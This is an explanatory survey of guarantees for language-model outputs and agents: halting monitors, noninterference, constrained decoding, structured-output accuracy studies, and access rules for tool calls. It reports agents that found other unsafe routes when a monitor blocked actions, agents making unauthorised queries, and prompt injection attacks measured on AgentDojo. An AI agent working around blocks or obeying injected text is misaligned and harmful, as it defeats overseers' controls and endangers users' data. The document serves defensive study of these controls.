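A monitor that only blocks actions can prevent some violations without getting the task done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which blocking stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This single study used one benchmark, and its measure combines failed tasks with unsafe ones, so it does not show how much blocking reduced capability.

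### Events that a monitor can only observe

Adding a deadline to the rule that every request must get an answer makes it a safety property. If the deadline is one hour, the rule is irreversibly broken once a request has gone an hour without an answer. A monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce this rule, because halting the agent doesn't get the request answered in time.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. It compares two rules. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by counting ticks after a failure and blocking logins in the meantime. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this one because, if three ticks pass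 without a delivery, the rule hasn't been broken yet, and the monitor can't prevent the fourth tick, which breaks it.

Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold:

1. In every run that breaks the rule, the breach is already final at some event that the monitor could have prevented.
2. It is decidable whether a given finite trace can still be part of a permitted run.
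3. The rule permits the empty trace, in which nothing has happened.

The last two conditions correspond to the wrapper's checker and its safe default. A rule can meet all three conditions without being useful. Schneider points out that a deadline becomes enforceable if it counts the target's steps instead of seconds, because the monitor can halt the target before it exceeds the limit. But halting the target leaves Alice without an answer.

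If harm counts as an event in the trace, the harm rule has the form of a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo the fact that an email hurt someone. But the harm happens after the email is sent, when the monitor can't prevent it and usually can't observe it. Sending the email is the last event the monitor can prevent, and the run has not yet broken the rule at that point, so the harm rule fails the first condition. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI safeguards in general, which can suppress only the events the system controls.

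A monitor can enforce a rule about the emails themselves, such as requiring the agent to use only templates from an approved list. Someone then has to use a model of the environment to show that emails that follow the rule do no harm.

### Rules that compare runs

The no-send rule is presumably meant to stop the contents of secret files from influencing emails. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that this requirement is different in kind from an ordinary rule. Let T be the set of all traces that a system can produce. An ordinary rule is a set P of permitted traces, and the system obeys it if T ⊆ P, which one can check trace by trace. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of permitted sets of traces, and the system obeys it if T ∈ H, which depends on how its traces compare with each other. One of the paper's examples is *noninterference*, which requires that removing the secret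 inputs would not change what outsiders observe. Another is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Suppose a secret file records whether a merger will go ahead. An agent reads it and then emails Bob to propose a meeting, on Thursday if the merger is on and on Friday if it is off. Bob can work out the secret from the day, but no single trace shows a leak. A trace in which the merger is on and the agent proposes Thursday could also come from an agent that leaks nothing because it always proposes Thursday.

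Therefore, no sound and transparent monitor can enforce noninterference by following one run at a time. To be transparent, it must leave alone both the agent that always proposes Thursday and the agent that always proposes Friday. Together, these two agents produce all four combinations of file contents and day, so the monitor must allow all four, including the two that the leaking agent produces. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) derives a similar result for rules about the purpose for which AI agents use information.

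Blocking can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks an ordinary rule but can break a hyperproperty. For example, suppose an agent emails Bob every four-digit number in turn, and a monitor suppresses the one email containing a secret PIN. Bob would have learned nothing about the PIN from the full list, but now he can identify it as the missing number.

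These limits apply to monitors that use only the current run. An operator could also run a second copy of the agent, with a dummy in place of the secret file, and let only that copy send email, so the emails can't depend on the secret. This requires a second run, but if the agent is deterministic and the file never influenced its emails, they stay exactly the same. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes a monitor that constructs extra traces for comparison. This monitor correctly confirmed a form of noninterference in cases where a monitor limited to observed traces reported a violation.

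### Over-blocking

A monitor that follows one run at a time can still guarantee noninterference if it enforces a stricter rule. The no-send rule is strict enough because emails sent before the agent reads the file can't depend on its contents, and the rule blocks all emails afterwards. This is a sound approximation, but it also blocks emails that would have revealed nothing. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a rule that forbids every run, which implies any safety property.

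Over-blocking is a capability cost, and one can separate it from the cost of secrecy itself. Let C be the set of agent policies under which no secret influences an email, and C′ the smaller set of those that never send an email after reading a secret file. Then

V − V(C′) = [V − V(C)] + [V(C) − V(C′)].

Here V − V(C) is the loss from secrecy itself, whatever the method of enforcement, and V(C) − V(C′) is the additional loss from over-blocking. Suppose the agent has 100 tasks. Sixty involve no secret file. In 30, it must update a secret file and then email a fixed notice that the update is done. In the other ten, it must email someone a summary of a secret file. Noninterference rules out only the ten summaries. The no-send rule blocks all 40 tasks that involve a secret file, so over-blocking accounts for 30 of them.

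The no-send rule can also conflict with the answer rule. If answers go out by email, an agent that has read a secret file can no longer answer anyone. It could answer all open requests before reading the file, but this requires planning ahead, which a simple halting monitor does not do, unlike shields for reinforcement learning agents.

A finer approximation is *taint tracking*, which labels data from secret files, follows the labels as the program copies and combines the data, and blocks only the emails that labelled data has reached. This works well in ordinary software, where much of the data is never combined with secret data. In a language model, every word can depend on everything the model has read, so a sound tracker has to label everything the model writes after reading a secret file, which has the same effect as the no-send rule. Designers can avoid this by dividing the work so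 that the model writing the email never reads the file.

For the harm rule, the approved list of templates is a sound approximation if the templates really are harmless, but it blocks every other useful email. The usual alternative is to have another AI model judge each message. The guarantee is then at best statistical, and a stricter threshold blocks more legitimate messages. Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them violations, and used half of the data to set each judge's threshold to certify a maximum rate of missed violations. With the maximum at 5 percent, every judge had to block every instruction. This result is little evidence about the judges, because the method needs at least 19 violations to certify 5 percent and each half contained only 17 or 18. With the maximum at 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent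 of the legitimate instructions.

Ray also ran a small agent through 949 test episodes with and without a judge. One judge blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell 7.4 percentage points, from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. Another blocked 12 percent of calls, and the share fell 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

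## Constrained decoding

A language model writes its reply one small piece of text at a time, and software can intervene before each piece. *Constrained decoding* uses this to guarantee the form of the whole reply, for instance that it is valid JSON. The software is a monitor of the kind described in the last section, and it is unusually well placed because the only events are pieces of text, it can prevent any of them, and it can replace a forbidden piece with another instead of halting the model.

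### How masking works

The pieces are *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position in the reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which the software converts into a probability. Without a constraint, the software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With a constraint, someone first writes a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are legal. Each round then has four steps:

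1. The model scores every token, given the text so far.
2. A grammar engine, which is an ordinary program, computes which tokens can still lead to a legal string.
3. The software masks all other tokens, meaning that it sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token from them.

Suppose a field must contain a whole number, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "forty", 0.3 to "4" and 0.2 to "about". Masking removes "forty" and "about", so "4" gets probability 1. The end marker is allowed only once the string is complete.

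The empty text can be extended to a legal string, and every decoding step keeps this possible, so any reply that reaches the end marker is legal. This holds for any model, even one with random weights, as long as the engine is correct and at least one permitted token always has a positive probability.

The second step is harder to program because a model's tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the next opening quotation mark. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) works out in advance which sequences of grammar units the vocabulary can produce, so the engine has less to check while the model writes. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) sorts the engine's internal states into classes and prepares masks for them in advance. With this method, a model generates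 JSON, Java, Go and Python almost as fast as it would without constraints.

### Form without correctness

Masking guarantees only the form of a reply. A JSON object that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is still valid JSON. A grammar can ensure that a program parses, but ruling out type errors requires stronger constraints, and verifying a formal proof requires a proof checker.

Even the form can fail if a length limit cuts the reply off. The engine ensures that an unfinished reply can still be completed validly, but not that the model completes it before the limit. This is probably why the share of valid replies in experiments often stays below 100 percent. When Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, turned on masking for six open models, the share rose from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, got valid JSON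 in 88.4 percent of replies from Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, when it had to reason inside the JSON. To guarantee a valid reply, the software would have to start masking tokens that prolong it while there is still room for the closing brackets, though the content might then break off mid-sentence.

### Legal replies with distorted probabilities

Masking also changes how often a model gives each legal reply. Suppose only Ax and By are legal, and a model begins with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. After A, it writes x with probability 0.01, and after B, it writes y with probability 0.9. Without masking, the model writes By ten times as often as Ax (0.09 versus 0.009). Masking forces x after A and y after B, so the model writes Ax with probability 0.9 and By with probability 0.1.

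Without a constraint, the model writes Ax with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and By with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. All its other replies are illegal. Masking doesn't change the first token's probabilities, because both A and B can lead to a legal string. The engine then permits only x after A and only y after B, so the model writes Ax with probability 0.9 and By with probability 0.1.

*Exact conditioning* instead keeps the model's own probabilities for whole legal strings and scales them up until they add to 1. The probabilities of the two legal strings total 0.099, so Ax gets 0.009/0.099, or about 0.09, and By gets about 0.91.

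| Reply | No constraint | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| By | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Anything illegal | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

The model assigns By ten times the probability of Ax, but masking makes Ax the more likely output. This happens because the engine checks only whether A can lead to a legal string, not how probable that string is. Suppose a field on a shop's website must contain either "In stock" or "Sold out", and for simplicity each letter is a token. A model that is about to write "It is sold out" begins with "I". The mask then forces the next letter to be "n", and the reply becomes "In stock". Listing the two options in the prompt makes this error much less likely. The distortion can also be large when the model has no preference among the legal strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers strings of five binary digits in which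 a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. There are 17 legal strings, so a model that assigns them equal probability should write 00000 one time in 17. With masking, it writes 00000 half the time.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) aimed for exact conditioning. The simplest way to achieve it is to let the model write freely, discard illegal replies and try again. This takes about ten attempts on average in the example, but it can take far too many if the model rarely produces a long legal string by itself. The alternative is to correct the token probabilities at each step. The right probability for a token is proportional to the model's probability multiplied by the chance that the model would produce a legal string if it continued freely from there. This chance is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, which gives weights of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 ×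 0.9 = 0.09, in the same proportion as before.

Computing these chances exactly is infeasible for most grammars, so Park and colleagues propose an algorithm called ASAp that starts with overestimates and lowers them as it samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) also describes this algorithm. In the example, ASAp starts with an estimate of 1 for both tokens, so it behaves like masking and will probably write Ax. It then lowers its estimate for A to 0.01, because 99 percent of the probability after A was illegal. On the next sample, A has a weight of 0.009 and B a weight of 0.1, so By already has a probability of about 0.92. Once ASAp has also sampled a string starting with B, the probabilities are exact.

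Park and colleagues report that on code and language tasks, ASAp often produced legal outputs with a higher probability under the model than those from masking. However, it needs many samples per prompt. For some simple grammars, including balanced brackets, *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) computes the chances exactly. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to fit the grammar. This improves masked output by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, without slowing generation.

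### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Masking can distort a model's output distribution without lowering its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't reduce expected accuracy if the mask allows the right answer and the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

Let Y\* be the right answer, written as a sequence of T tokens. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at position t, when everything before that position matches Y\*. Masking removes none of the tokens in Y\* and divides the probability of each by Zₜ. Therefore

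P(Y\* with masking) = P(Y\* without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y\* without masking),

because no Zₜ is greater than 1. If By is the right answer in the example, Z₁ is 1 and Z₂ is 0.9, so accuracy rises from 0.09 to 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. If Ax is right, Z₂ is 0.01 and accuracy rises from 0.009 to 0.9. Masking helps in both cases, but exact conditioning would be about nine times as accurate if By is right and a tenth as accurate if Ax is right. Which method is better depends on how far one can trust the model's own probabilities.

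The result also holds if the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random. If those picks would produce a correct, legal answer without masking, then masking removes only less probable tokens and the answer stays the same. Under these conditions, masking either leaves capability unchanged or improves it.

The theorem counts every illegal reply as wrong, which is fair if a program would reject it. But a rejection also alerts someone to the failure. Suppose By is right. Without masking, the model gives a legal but wrong answer 0.9 percent of the time, and a parser catches the 90.1 percent of replies that are illegal. With masking, it gives a legal but wrong answer 90 percent of the time, and a parser can't detect these errors. An operator who can retry or ask a person may therefore prefer the unmasked model, even though it is right slightly less often.

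The theorem also applies only if the grammar permits everything the user would accept. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that set off code from text. Nguyen and colleagues count such replies as failures because their prompt and grammar don't allow for the fence. But if the user's software strips the fence, the grammar excludes correct answers.

### Leaving room for reasoning

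The theorem holds the reasoning fixed, but a strict grammar may not allow any reasoning. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that this restriction can make some problems unsolvable.

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The proof compares them with threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with fixed depth and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. Multiplication and sorting are in TC0, but researchers doubt that it includes problems that require long chains of dependent steps.

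According to earlier work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, a circuit of this kind can reproduce one pass through a transformer if the number of layers is fixed and the precision of its arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input length. If only finitely many replies are legal, the longest has some fixed length of k tokens, so the transformer makes at most k passes, however long the question is. Stacking k circuits of fixed depth gives another circuit of fixed depth, so the whole system can only solve problems in TC0.

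For example, it probably loses the ability to determine whether a traveller can get from one station to another in any network of one-way lines, even though the yes-or-no answer takes only one token. This problem is complete for the class NL, so it is outside TC0 unless the two classes are equal, and most researchers believe they are not. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer that must answer immediately can solve the problem for networks of every size.

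Extending the grammar to allow any sequence of reasoning tokens before the answer restores the lost computational power. The answer must still follow the original format, so the guarantee on it is as strong as before. For every polynomial-time Turing machine, Banerjee and colleagues construct a fixed-depth transformer that writes one step of the computation per token and then gives the machine's result.

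The transformer in this second result is built for the purpose, so training might not produce one like it. The first result also applies without masking, since a model that answers in one word out of habit has the same limitation as one that a grammar forces to do so. It also concerns inputs of unlimited size. Any length limit makes the number of possible replies finite, but a limit of 10,000 tokens leaves plenty of room to reason about most questions. The theorem matters when the longest legal reply is short compared with the work the question requires.

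Banerjee and colleagues derive a decoding method from this, also called CRANE. The model writes freely until it produces an opening delimiter, such as a double angle bracket, and the software then applies the grammar until the closing delimiter. On word problems that require a formula as the answer, CRANE beat masking from the first token by 3 to 18 points across nine models, and reasoning without masking by 2 to 10. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, got 29 percent right with either of the other methods and 38 percent with CRANE. In translating English arguments into formal logic, Llama 3.1 8B got 32 percent right without masking, 39 percent with masking from the first token and 46 percent with CRANE.

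The delimiters weaken the guarantee, because a model that never writes the opening delimiter is never constrained. On the word problems, between 88 and 100 percent of CRANE's formulas were valid. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by Nguyen's group, uses the end marker as the trigger instead. When the model produces its end marker, the software makes it write a JSON answer before stopping. This also keeps the reasoning from being cut short, which may happen when a trigger such as an opening brace appears in the middle of it. With this method, Llama 3 8B solved 77.9 percent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.7 percent when a larger model extracted the answer from its free text.

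### The dispute over measured losses

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much structured output reduces capability. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. On school maths problems, when the prompt specified JSON with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 23.4 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 76.0 to 49.3 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's barely fell.

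These losses came from instructions alone, without masking. About 60 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to the maths problems also had parsing errors, which probably explains most of its decline. In another task, Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names. For this task, Tam and colleagues used *JSON mode*, an option developers offer for getting JSON replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning came too late to help. JSON mode did well on classification, where the model only has to choose a label. A later test of GPT-4o mini used an option that strictly enforces a given set of fields. Accuracy was lower than with free text on the maths problems (91.7 percent against 94.6) but higher on Last Letter (86.1 against 83.1).

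The company .txt, which sells constrained-decoding software, published a rebuttal on 20 November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that the structured and unstructured runs had used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the task on Llama 3 8B with matched prompts, and masking raised accuracy from 73 to 77 percent with a JSON prompt and from 66 to 68 percent with a plain-text one. But four points on 150 questions is only six answers, and Kurt's grammar helped by allowing only answers of exactly four letters. The criticism of the prompts is stronger than the evidence that masking improves accuracy.

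In April 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from that of enforcing it by masking. They tested six open models and four closed ones on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, the open models averaged 61.5 percent with free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 percent when masking also enforced it. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. The prompt alone produced it in 36 of these, and it appeared only with masking in the other three.

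Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even in invalid replies. A program that accepts only valid replies would have rejected 44 percent of the replies generated without masking, so masking would probably have increased accuracy for its users.

Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned before formatting. Answering freely and then reformatting the answer in a second call significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two. Thinking in a hidden scratchpad first improved 43 and worsened 11. One reason for the loss may be that 71 percent of the structured replies were shorter than the free ones. Correct answers were most likely to become incorrect where the format changed the length of the reply most.

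Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average when the prompt requested a format, so the losses in open models are not inherent to structured output. Masking did cause one large loss. When the software enforced an XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the maths problems was 59 points lower than with free text, whereas requesting the format in the prompt alone lowered it by less than three points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training in structured output had concentrated on JSON. The drop in accuracy is consistent with the theorem about masking, because the mask also changed the reasoning.

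In June 2026, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argued that the loss depends on how much capacity a model has to spare. The study added a useful control, a prose prompt that requested the same information as the JSON prompt and was nearly as long. On 100 hard competition problems, the results were as follows (percent correct):

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
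| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Much of Haiku's loss came from truncation. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 percent of its JSON replies, and quadrupling the limit brought its accuracy back up to 84.0 percent. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped. Both models did about as well as with free text, or better, when the JSON had only one field for reasoning and one for the answer. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues, who also used simple fields, found no loss for Haiku.

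Scores fell most when a model answered without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 56 to 17 percent when the JSON had only an answer field. GPT-4o mini fell from 60 to 10 percent when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it wrote out no reasoning first. These are the conditions of the CRANE theorem, although Fan didn't test masking.

The evidence that strong models also lose accuracy is weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on another set of competition problems, but this could be chance. Sonnet seemed unaffected, but that is also uncertain because it scored only 60 and 63 percent in a later rerun with the detailed JSON prompt. Fan attributes those scores to changes in the provider's service.

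### Constraining the answer and constraining the reasoning

An October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked runs of eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and required format for both. It distinguished constraints on the format of a reply, on which answers are valid, and on the reasoning. With the first two kinds, masking never lowered a model's average accuracy on the maths and Last Letter tasks.

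Some of the gains are weak evidence about capability. Gemma 2 9B went from 0 to 86.7 percent on the school maths problems in JSON because almost none of its unmasked replies met the strict format. The more informative comparisons let the model reason freely before writing a JSON answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Last Letter. In the last column, the model had to reason inside the JSON, with both the format and the answer length enforced.

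| Model | Free reasoning, no masking | Format of answer enforced | Answer length also enforced | Reasoning inside JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 93.3 |

Enforcing the format often made no difference because the models already followed it, but requiring the answer to have exactly four letters helped every model in the table. One model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but wrote "oya" without the constraint and "oyaa" with it. A constraint on the answer can correct a mistake when the reasoning that led to the answer is sound, and it does no harm if the right answer always satisfies it.

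Putting the reasoning inside the JSON had much less predictable effects. It ruined Llama 3 8B's performance, slightly reduced Qwen3.5 27B's and improved Qwen3 8B's. Llama 3 8B's JSON runs scored zero even without the mask, so the required format caused the failure, not the mask.

Nguyen and colleagues also constrained the reasoning itself by forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually improved results on maths problems, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B on competition problems by 6.6 points. Knowing which lines of reasoning a rule can safely exclude requires knowing which ones lead to right answers, and this is usually unknown until the model has solved the problem.

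Even a rule that applies only to the answer can reduce accuracy if it excludes the wording the model would naturally use. In a small test, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but allowed them to answer only with other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, though it didn't have to, since every review still had a suitable label. The prompt still told the models to answer "Positive" or "Negative", and a prompt that listed the permitted words might have avoided some of the loss.

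## Type-checked and rule-checked tool calls

An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, short structured texts that specify a program and its inputs. Masking can guarantee that every call has the right format. But a well-formed call can still send the wrong file to the wrong person, so many systems check each call again before it runs.

### The path of one call

Suppose Alice asks an office assistant to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary to Bob. The model reads the document and writes a call to a tool named send_email, with Bob's address in one field and the summary in another. Software then handles the call in four steps:

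1. A *schema check* compares the call with a description of the tool. It guarantees that the tool exists, that no required field is missing and that each value is of the right kind, such as text or a whole number.
2. A *type check* applies if the model writes a program that makes several calls. It guarantees that each part of the program receives the kind of value it expects, so a list of contacts can't end up in a field for a single address.
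3. Access rules decide whether the call may run, given who asked for it and what the agent has done so far. They guarantee that no forbidden call runs.
4. The tool runs and returns its result to the agent.

The schema check and the type check need only the model's text, so they give output-level guarantees. Checking access rules also requires a record of the run, so the checker is a monitor of the kind Schneider studied. These guarantees are hard if the checking software is correct and no call can bypass it. They don't cover what the tool does once it runs.

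A schema check hardly reduces capability, because the tool would reject a malformed call anyway. The effects of type checks and access rules on capability are less obvious.

### Type checks while the model writes

A compiler normally checks types after a program is finished. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an engine that checks them while a model is writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. When the tested models wrote TypeScript that failed to compile, 94 percent of the errors were type errors and only 6 percent were grammar errors, so a mask based on grammar alone could have prevented few of them.

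The engine has to determine whether an unfinished program can still become a well-typed one. Suppose the variable num holds a number and the model has just written "parseInt(num". The function parseInt accepts only text, so closing the bracket would be a type error. The engine searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds ".toString()", and lets the model write it. Without this constraint, CodeLlama 34B left the number unconverted, and the program didn't compile. With the constraint, the model added ".toString()" and completed the program correctly.

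Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks. When the models wrote new programs or translated them from Python, type constraints reduced compile errors by 75 percent on one set and 52 percent on the other. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5 percent for new programs and 5.0 percent for translations. Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on new programs in one set. Most programs had already compiled without the constraints, and a program that compiles can still give wrong results. When the models repaired programs that didn't compile, the share that passed rose by a relative 37 percent. The constraints made generation take 39 to 52 percent longer.

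In one of the corrected programs, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing for some inputs. The engine forced the model to add another statement, and the model added "return 1". The type system requires only that the function return a number, whether or not it is the right one.

The experiment could not have found a loss of capability, because Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only those that had failed to compile. This is a fair way to simulate an engine that never blocks a program the compiler accepts. But the real engine supports only part of TypeScript and requires type annotations in some places where the compiler doesn't, so it would block some programs that compile, and the experiment doesn't measure how many.

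The result still counts against the idea that only restricted systems can have guarantees. Mündler and colleagues prove their method sound for a core language that is Turing-complete. A type checker can still accept or reject every program in that language, because it may reject some that would have run without error.

### Rules about where data came from

Access rules often depend on *information-flow labels*, which record where data came from or who may read it. Taint tracking uses these labels to protect secrets, and they can also protect an agent from hostile text. Anyone can put an instruction in a web page or document, and a model that reads it may obey it, which is called *prompt injection*. If the software labels such text as untrusted, a rule can block any tool calls the text may have influenced.

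*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind called FORGE. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before a call runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards and applies the access rules. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted text and secret data. If Bob works for another company, the assistant can therefore send him a summary of the supplier's document unless it has already opened a secret file.

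People write the rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. Datalog is less expressive than an ordinary programming language, and in return its evaluation always finishes with a single verdict. This restriction applies only to the rules; FORGE treats the agent as a black box, so the agent can be any program.

FORGE guarantees that a call never runs if the rules deny it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant call and the graph includes every relevant influence. The guarantee covers only the rules as written. A language model can translate rules from English into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is faithful, so Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking it before use.

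#### What the rules cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In another 949 runs, the output of a tool contains hostile instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and several defences. The simplest repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, and they combined this with a filter or with one of two sets of FORGE rules (all figures are percentages):

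| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 56.9 | 25.2 |
| Repeated request | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| Repeated request, tool filter | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| Repeated request, provenance rule | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |
| Repeated request, information-flow rule | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |

The information-flow rule, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids all consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Many tasks require the agent to read something and then act on it, so this rule lowered performance by 50.5 percentage points compared with the repeated request alone. The provenance rule checks, for each call, whether the user requested the effect and whether the recipient or target came from a permitted source. It can allow a call even if the agent has read untrusted text, and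 it lowered performance by 21.2 points.

The two rules stopped almost the same share of attacks, so on this benchmark the stricter rule's extra 29-point loss added very little protection. The stricter rule guarantees more, because the provenance rule still lets untrusted text influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes. Whether that stronger guarantee justifies the loss depends on what a wrong choice among permitted actions could do.

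The attack figures include cases where the agent attempted a hostile call and FORGE blocked it. Without those cases, the success rate was 0.2 percent for the provenance rule and 0.3 percent for the information-flow rule. The remaining successes came through the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

#### Rules that improve results

Access rules increased the share of tasks completed on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's written rules for an airline and a shop into Datalog. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for the shop. GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, from 63.0 to 77.5 percent, which was the largest gain overall, while Gemini's airline score fell by 1.5 points.

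Capability improved because following the company's rules was part of the task. An agent fails if it cancels a booking the customer had no right to cancel. FORGE blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, so the agent can do something else. The rule contains part of the right answer, as the four-letter constraint does on Last Letter.

An agent can also comply with a rule after FORGE blocks its tool call. In a multi-agent system that searches a database of drug labels, a rule required each agent to get a supervisor's approval before querying. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, because after each refusal they requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average trial took 67 seconds with enforcement, compared with 59 without.

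#### Combinations of permitted calls

Rules applied to each call separately can miss a forbidden result that takes several calls to produce. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore uses a list of combinations that may not occur in one session, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. When one agent delegates work to another, the second gets at most the first's permissions and inherits all its prohibitions. Muruaga proves that no forbidden combination can occur if the list is complete and the software admits calls one at a time.

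In testing, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. On AgentDojo, the success rate of data leaks fell from between 75 and 100 percent to zero. Harmful changes to data were harder to stop: even with an added check that calls fit the declared task, 12.1 percent of attempts succeeded, down from 90.5 percent. This is probably because a leak requires both reading and sending data, whereas a harmful change may need only one call of a type that the task itself requires. The rules lowered task completion by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

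*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller performance loss, but with a weaker guarantee. PACE checks a call's origins and authority just before it runs, and the agents lost at most three points on full benchmarks. Its formal guarantee applies in full only to a certified version, in which the final call must keep untrusted or secret data cut off from unsafe effects. The paper clearly distinguishes this from the version in the experiments, which could restore a call that one of the checks had blocked, or repair a call without checking the result again. The tested version is still a good defence, but the performance loss under the certified version is unknown.

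### Plans fixed before the data arrives

In a *plan-first* design, an agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that the text cannot choose them. The best-known example is CaMeL, which uses two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted data, for instance to summarise a document, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and passes the data along without showing it to the planning model.

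The resulting guarantee is called *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. In the example with Alice, the supplier's document can affect the wording of the summary but can't make the assistant open another file, because no step in the plan opens one.

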